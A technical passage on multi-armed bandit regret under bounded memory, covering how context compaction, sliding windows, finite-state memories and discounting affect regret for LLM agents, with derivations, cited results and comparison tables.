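Let G be an upper bound on this ratio. If G is small, the agent can lose a lot of reward only at steps where it learns a lot. For Thompson sampling with K options and rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio never exceeds K/2, so G is 5 for ten options. At a step with an expected regret of 0.1, the agent must then gain at least 0.1²/5 = 0.002 nats of information. After about 1,150 such steps, it would have nothing left to learn about which option is best.

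The regret bound takes three steps to prove:

1. The expected regret at each step is at most √(G × information gained at that step).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these T square roots add up to at most √(G × T × total information gained).
3. The gains add up to the total fall in the entropy of A*. The entropy starts at H and can't go below zero, so the total is at most H.

Together they give

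Bayesian regret ≤ √(G·H·T),

which is about 3,400 for ten options and a million steps.

According to *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), every algorithm satisfies a bound of this kind, with its own average information ratio in place of G. The bound in *Reason for Future, Act for Now* contains a similar entropy term. For some algorithms, though, the information ratio has no useful upper limit. For example, a greedy agent stuck on B still has positive expected regret but learns almost nothing from further pulls of B about whether A is better, so its ratio can become very large.

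### What each compaction adds

The third step of the proof fails if the agent forgets, because it can learn something, lose it at a compaction and learn it again. The information it gains over the whole run can then exceed H. The extension below is a new derivation that adapts Russo and Van Roy's proof, but it is not one of their results.

Between compactions, the agent only adds to its context, so its gains still equal the fall in entropy. At a compaction, a summary replaces the context. The summary can't contain more information about A* than the text it came from, so on average the entropy stays the same or rises. If each of N compactions raises it by h, the agent can gain at most H + N·h nats over the run, and

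Bayesian regret ≤ √(G·T·(H + N·h)).

If the losses differ, their sum replaces N·h. An agent that clears its whole context returns to entropy H each time. The table shows the bound for ten options and a million steps.

| What the agent does | Most it can gain (nats) | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history | 2.3 | 3,400 |
| Compacts 100 times and loses 0.1 nat each time | 12.3 | 7,800 |
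| Starts afresh every 10,000 steps | 230 | 34,000 |

An agent that is certain A beats B before a compaction, and 98 per cent certain afterwards, loses about 0.1 nat. That is a small loss, but a hundred such losses more than double the bound.

With a fixed-size context window, the number of compactions grows in proportion to T. If the agent compacts every m steps and loses h nats each time, the regret bound approaches T·√(G·h/m), which is linear in T. For h = 0.1 and m = 10,000, the bound grows by 0.007 per step. After 100 million steps, it is about 710,000, compared with 34,000 with the full history.

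The regret bound grows more slowly than T if the total loss does. A total loss of order T^a, for a between 0 and 1, gives a bound of order T^((1+a)/2), which is √T for a = 0, T^(3/4) for a = 1/2 and T for a = 1. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 nat at its first compaction, 0.05 at the second, 0.033 at the third and so on. A hundred compactions then lose about 0.5 nats in total, and the bound after a million steps is about 3,800. For the losses to shrink this way, the agent would have to write more precise summaries as its evidence accumulates. A summary with exact counts has h = 0, so any number of compactions leaves the bound unchanged.

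Only information about which option is best counts toward the budget. An agent can forget the exact payout rate of a clearly poor option with almost no loss, which supports the view that summaries should keep only what matters for reward. Even the summary "A is better with probability 73 per cent, B with 27" has h = 0, although it omits the counts. But to update correctly from that summary, the agent would have to average over every record that could have produced those percentages, which is much harder than updating counts.

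The formula gives an upper bound, and the true regret can be far lower. In the example with 100 compactions, each one adds about 44 to the bound on average. If the second-best option has an average reward 0.2 below the best option's, the agent would have to choose it more than 200 times after every compaction to add that much regret. An agent that gives this option only a 2 per cent chance of being best will usually rule it out again much sooner.

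### The assumption of a true posterior

The derivation requires the agent to choose each option with exactly the probability that it is best, given the summary and everything since. A language model that misreads its summary does not meet this condition. In 2019 My Phan, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Justin Domke proved that even a small persistent error in the posterior can give Thompson sampling linear regret. Such an error can cause too much exploration as well as too little. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, and the agent's approximate posterior always leaves B a 1 per cent chance of being better. The agent then loses 0.002 per step on average, or 2,000 over a million steps, even though it has lost no evidence. Phan and her colleagues also showed that a little forced exploration can repair some of the errors that cause too little exploration.

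An agent's remaining actions carry evidence about the results it has forgotten, as with the lone entry "A, paid" earlier, so the true posterior depends on those actions too. Suppose one option pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.5, and the agent doesn't know which is which. After a long run, its context holds only the last ten pulls, all of A, and six of them paid. These rewards are almost uninformative, since six successes in ten are about equally likely at either rate. But the agent chose A ten times in a row because of earlier results that are no longer in its context. If agents like this one settle on the better option in 95 per cent of long runs, that choice is 19 to 1 evidence for A, so the probability that A is better is about 95 per cent.

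The agent should count this evidence only once. If it keeps choosing A because of it until the context again holds ten pulls of A, the new choices only repeat the old conclusion and add no support for A. An agent that multiplied the odds by 19 after every truncation would soon be almost certain of A, even in the 5 per cent of runs where it had settled on the wrong option. Using past choices properly requires knowing how reliable they were, and an LLM agent generally lacks this information.

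### A sliding window when nothing changes

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse an agent that keeps only its last τ steps. It computes an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) score for each option from that window and picks the highest. They designed this algorithm, sliding-window UCB, for payouts that change, but their bound also covers constant ones. If an option pays Δ less than the best on average, the agent pulls it at most on the order of

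(T/τ) · log τ / Δ²

times, apart from a smaller term that does not depend on T. For a fixed window, this is linear in T. The agent has to collect enough evidence against B to fill out each new window, because the old evidence keeps dropping out.

With Δ = 0.2, a window of 10,000 steps and the smallest exploration bonus the theorem permits, the main term allows about 460 pulls of B per window. Over a million steps, that adds up to about 46,000 pulls and a regret of about 9,200. If the same algorithm keeps its whole history, the figures are about 690 pulls and a regret of 140.

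These are upper bounds, so the actual loss may be smaller, but it is certain to grow linearly with the length of the run. Once the last result for B leaves the window, B counts as untried and the agent has to pull it again, so it pulls B at least once every 10,000 steps or so, however long the run. Garivier and Moulines note that in a constant environment the best window is the whole history. Baudry and colleagues got logarithmic regret from short windows, but they gave each option its own window, let it grow slowly and kept the pull counts.

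### Bounded recall against an opponent

Fixed reward probabilities may not describe how customers, markets and rival programs respond. For such cases, theorists let an opponent choose the rewards and compare the agent's total reward with that of the best single option over the whole run. Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, study agents whose choice may depend only on the last L rounds. After each round, the agent sees the reward every option would have given, so it does not need to explore.

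They prove that the lowest achievable regret per round is of order 1/√L, so regret over the whole run is of order T/√L. With L = 10,000 and T = one million, that is about 10,000, up to constant factors, compared with 1,000 for an agent that remembers everything. An agent can reach this rate by restarting a standard algorithm, Hedge, every L rounds. Hedge picks options at random, with weights that grow exponentially with what each option would have earned so far. The derivation above gave the same growth rate for an agent that periodically starts afresh, although that agent saw only the rewards of its own choices.

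With the same memory, a sliding window can do far worse than restarting. In the worst case, Hedge on the last L rounds has constant regret per round. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) shows that even if the window covers a tenth of the run, regret is linear in T at any learning rate, while restarts keep it at order √T.

Suppose option A pays 1 and option B pays 0 for 20 rounds, and the payoffs then swap every 20 rounds. An agent always picks whichever option paid more over the last 30 rounds. When A starts to pay again, the window holds 10 rounds in which A paid and 20 in which B did. For the next 10 rounds, each new round in which A pays replaces an old one in which A also paid, so the totals don't change. The agent switches to A only for the last four or five rounds of the stretch. It therefore earns at most a quarter of the possible reward, while an agent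 that always picked A would earn half.

Schneider and Vodrahalli prove more generally that any rule that uses only the last L rounds and ignores their order has constant regret per round in the worst case. In a bandit with fixed payout probabilities, order is irrelevant and the counts are a sufficient statistic. Against an opponent, totals are still enough if they cover the whole history, because ordinary Hedge uses nothing else, but not if they cover only a window. A summary of the last 30 rounds is therefore riskier than one of the same length that covers the whole history.

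### Context length and next-token predictors

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to models that predict the next token. The model predicts the next event, and a decision-maker then picks an action at random, strongly favoring actions that suit the prediction. A model that is accurate on its training data can still do badly if an opponent chooses the events. For example, if the model always gives "1" a probability of one third, the decision-maker will usually bet on 0, even when the opponent always plays 1.

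If the model can read the whole history, a remedy is to replace it with a new model that copies it until regret becomes higher than bad luck would explain. After that, the new model predicts each event from its frequency so far, which makes the decision-maker behave much like Hedge. On sequences from the training distribution, the switch almost never happens, so the two models are nearly identical there.

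The remedy fails in general if the new model has the same limited context length as the old one. When the new model should switch depends on how much regret has built up, and part of that record lies outside its context. Mohri and colleagues prove this with two models that generate very different long sequences but the same distribution of stretches of L tokens, so a model with a context of L tokens can't distinguish them. For a context half as long as the run, they construct a predictor for which every replacement with the same context length either differs from it by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or has a regret above 1/24 per round against some opponent.

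Extra context solves the problem, because a new model that can read L′ tokens instead of L has regret per round of order 1/√(L′−L), up to logarithmic factors. But the constants and logarithmic factors are large. With 10,000 extra tokens, a million rounds and a limit of 0.0001 on the distance between the two models, the stated bound is about 0.16 per round, for rewards between −1 and 1.

In their experiments, small transformers learned the switching behaviour. A model trained on repaired data had vanishing regret on all eight kinds of test sequence and kept the original model's advantage on its own training distribution. Each run had 1,024 steps and fitted into the context, so the experiments do not test the bounded case. Mohri and colleagues also stress that their setting is not a bandit. The decision-maker sees every event whatever it does, while an LLM agent that never tries a repair doesn't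 find out whether it would have worked.

### Fixed memories and growing counters

In 1970 Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman worked out how well an agent can do with a memory of m states. The agent knows the two payout probabilities but not which option has which, and its rule for updating the memory doesn't change over time. For rewards of 0 or 1, let λ be the larger of the two ratios between the options' success probabilities and between their failure probabilities, each taken so that it exceeds 1. The largest share of steps that the agent can spend on the better option in the long run is

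λ^(m−1) / (λ^(m−1) + 1).

With success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the ratios are 1.4 for successes and 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 for failures, so λ is 1.67. An agent with ten states can pick the better option at most about 99 per cent of the time, so it loses at least 2,000 successes over a million steps. With 20 states the minimum loss is about 12. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, λ is only 1.04, and an agent with 20 states can pick the better option at most about 68 per cent of the time.

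Regret therefore grows linearly with the horizon for any fixed number of memory states, though the slope can be tiny. To make mistakes ever more rarely, an agent has to become ever more certain, but a fixed memory has a most certain state, and an unlucky run of results can always lead the agent out of it.

A raw window of fixed length is also a finite memory, and it uses its states badly. If the window holds ten pulls, all of A, and A pays with probability 0.7, a run of ten failures fills the window about once in 240,000 steps. The agent then has no evidence that A ever paid. The rate of these runs does not fall over time. Ten more failures would barely change the estimate of an agent that has counted 700,000 successes in a million pulls of A.

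Counters can represent growing certainty because they get longer, though very slowly. A counter needs 20 bits to reach a million and 30 to reach a billion. Ten options with two counters each therefore need 400 bits for counts up to a million and 600 for counts up to a billion. Cover and Hellman's limit does not apply to a memory that grows this way. An agent that also knows the step number can escape the limit too, but the step number is itself a counter whose length grows with log T.

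These results agree with the information budget. In a bandit with constant payouts, exact counters lose nothing at a compaction, so the agent has nothing to relearn. A fixed window discards evidence at a constant rate, and its regret bound is linear. How fast regret grows depends on what the memory holds as well as its size. A few hundred bits of counts can support √T regret over a million steps, while a window of 10,000 full records leaves a permanent error.

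### Too few counters for the options

If there are very many options, even the counts may take too much room. *A Sharp Memory-Regret Trade-Off for Multi-Pass Streaming Bandits* (Agarwal, Khanna and Patil, 2022) studies an agent that reads through a list of K options and can store the names and statistics of only a few. It can pull only stored options. If it discards one, it loses that option's statistics and can't try it again until its next pass through the list.

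Suppose an agent has to choose among 100 suppliers but has room for notes on only four. If it spends a long time comparing the first four, it loses reward whenever a much better supplier comes later. If it moves on after a few orders from each, it may discard the best supplier before it has enough evidence to recognise it. Agarwal and colleagues derive a lower bound on worst-case regret from this tradeoff. The table shows the bound's growth rate for different numbers of passes and its value at a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

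| Passes through the list | Growth of regret | At T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 3 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| Room for all K options | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

An agent that can store only a small, fixed number of options can reach these rates, up to a factor that depends on K and the number of passes. More memory barely helps until it can hold a sizeable share of the list. More passes help much more, and about log log T of them bring regret close to order √(KT). With about log T passes, an algorithm that David Liau and colleagues published in 2018 comes close to the best possible regret on each individual problem, also using a constant number of counters.

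An LLM agent can make another pass only if the list of options still exists somewhere. It can recover from hastily rejecting a supplier if it keeps the list of suppliers in a file, but not if all it has is a summary containing only the current favourites.

Regret can also stay sublinear with little memory when the rewards follow no fixed probabilities. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) gives an algorithm for n options that receives only the reward of the option it picks. Its regret is of order n·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Its memory grows with the horizon T, as counters do, but only as a power of log(nT).

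If the agent sees every option's reward, *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) puts the achievable regret at order √(nT/S) for n options, T steps and a memory of size S, again up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 options and a million steps, increasing the memory from 100 to 10,000 lowers the regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000. This holds if the rewards don't depend on the agent's choices. If an opponent can adapt to the agent's past choices, the agent needs a memory of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, just to keep its regret sublinear. A user who changes requests in response to the agent's answers is closer to this second case.

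### When forgetting helps

Old evidence can mislead an agent if the reward probabilities change. Garivier and Moulines simulated three options over 10,000 steps. Option 1 always gave a reward with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.3. Option 3 gave a reward with probability 0.4, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability was 0.9. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly, because it had rarely tried option 3 and its estimate was still uncertain. After step 5,000, it took a very long time to return to option 1. If it had pulled option 3 about 2,000 times at a rate of 0.9, it would need another 8,000 pulls at 0.4 before the average fell to 0.5, and only 5,000 steps remained. Versions of UCB that used a sliding window or discounted old rewards recovered much faster.

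The lower an algorithm's regret when payouts are fixed, the longer it can miss a change in them. Ordinary UCB pulls a poor option only about log T times in T steps, so it can miss an improvement in that option for order T/log T steps. Garivier and Moulines prove that UCB's regret can be that large when payouts change. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T in such problems, even if payouts change only twice.

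The right window depends on how often the environment changes. If there are C changes in T steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of

2·√(T·log T / C)

steps. For four changes in a million steps, that is about 3,700. The number of wrong choices is then of order √(C·T·log T). If C grows as T^β, this becomes T^((1+β)/2), apart from the logarithm. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) cites a rate of the same form for Thompson sampling with a sliding window.

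This exponent has the same form as the one for lost evidence in the derivation above, because the agent also has to relearn when the environment changes. If the environment changes at a steady rate, C is proportional to T and the bound becomes linear in T. A memory that forgets at a steady rate is then much less of a disadvantage, because even a perfect record would soon be out of date.

Discounting has a practical advantage over a sliding window, because the agent doesn't have to store the recent steps. It multiplies each option's count and total reward by a factor γ slightly below 1 at every step and adds the new result. As *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) points out, the size of this memory depends only on the number of options. The paper sets

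γ = 1 − K^(−1/3)·(T/V)^(−2/3),

where V limits the total amount by which the average rewards may drift over the run. For two options, a million steps and V = 10, the agent in effect remembers about the last 2,700 steps. Discounted counts are not a sufficient statistic when payouts change, but they are enough for low regret.

An exact Bayesian with a correct model of how the world changes never gains by deleting evidence, because the posterior already gives outdated results little weight. Forgetting helps agents that treat old and new results alike. An LLM agent may treat them alike after compaction, since a summary such as "the test server failed in 30 of 100 runs" omits that all 30 failures came before last week's repair. If the summary includes dates for its counts, the agent can discount the old results later and still use them if the fault returns.

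### Growth rates by type of memory

The rates below omit constant factors. In the rows on information losses and restarts, regret is averaged over the prior.

| Memory | Growth of regret | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history or exact counts | √T; log T for a fixed gap between options | Thompson sampling from the exact posterior; constant payouts |
| Summaries that lose h nats at each of N compactions | √(T·(H + N·h)) | The derivation above; sampling from the true posterior given the summary; constant payouts |
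| Context cleared every L steps | T/√L | Same conditions |
| Last τ steps, with UCB | At most T·log τ/τ | Garivier and Moulines; constant payouts and a fixed gap |
| Last L rounds, with the best rule | T/√L | Schneider and Vodrahalli; an opponent sets the rewards; the agent sees all of them |
| Last L rounds, with their order ignored | Linear, for any L | Same conditions |
| A fixed number of states m | Linear, with a slope that shrinks exponentially in m | Cover and Hellman; two known payout probabilities; an update rule that never changes |
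| Counters for a few of K options | From T^(2/3) for one pass towards √T for many | Agarwal and colleagues; constant payouts; the agent can pull only stored options |
| Any memory, with a lasting error in the posterior | Linear in the worst case | Phan and colleagues; constant payouts |
| Window fitted to C changes | √(C·T·log T) | Garivier and Moulines; T and C known in advance; gaps that don't shrink with T |
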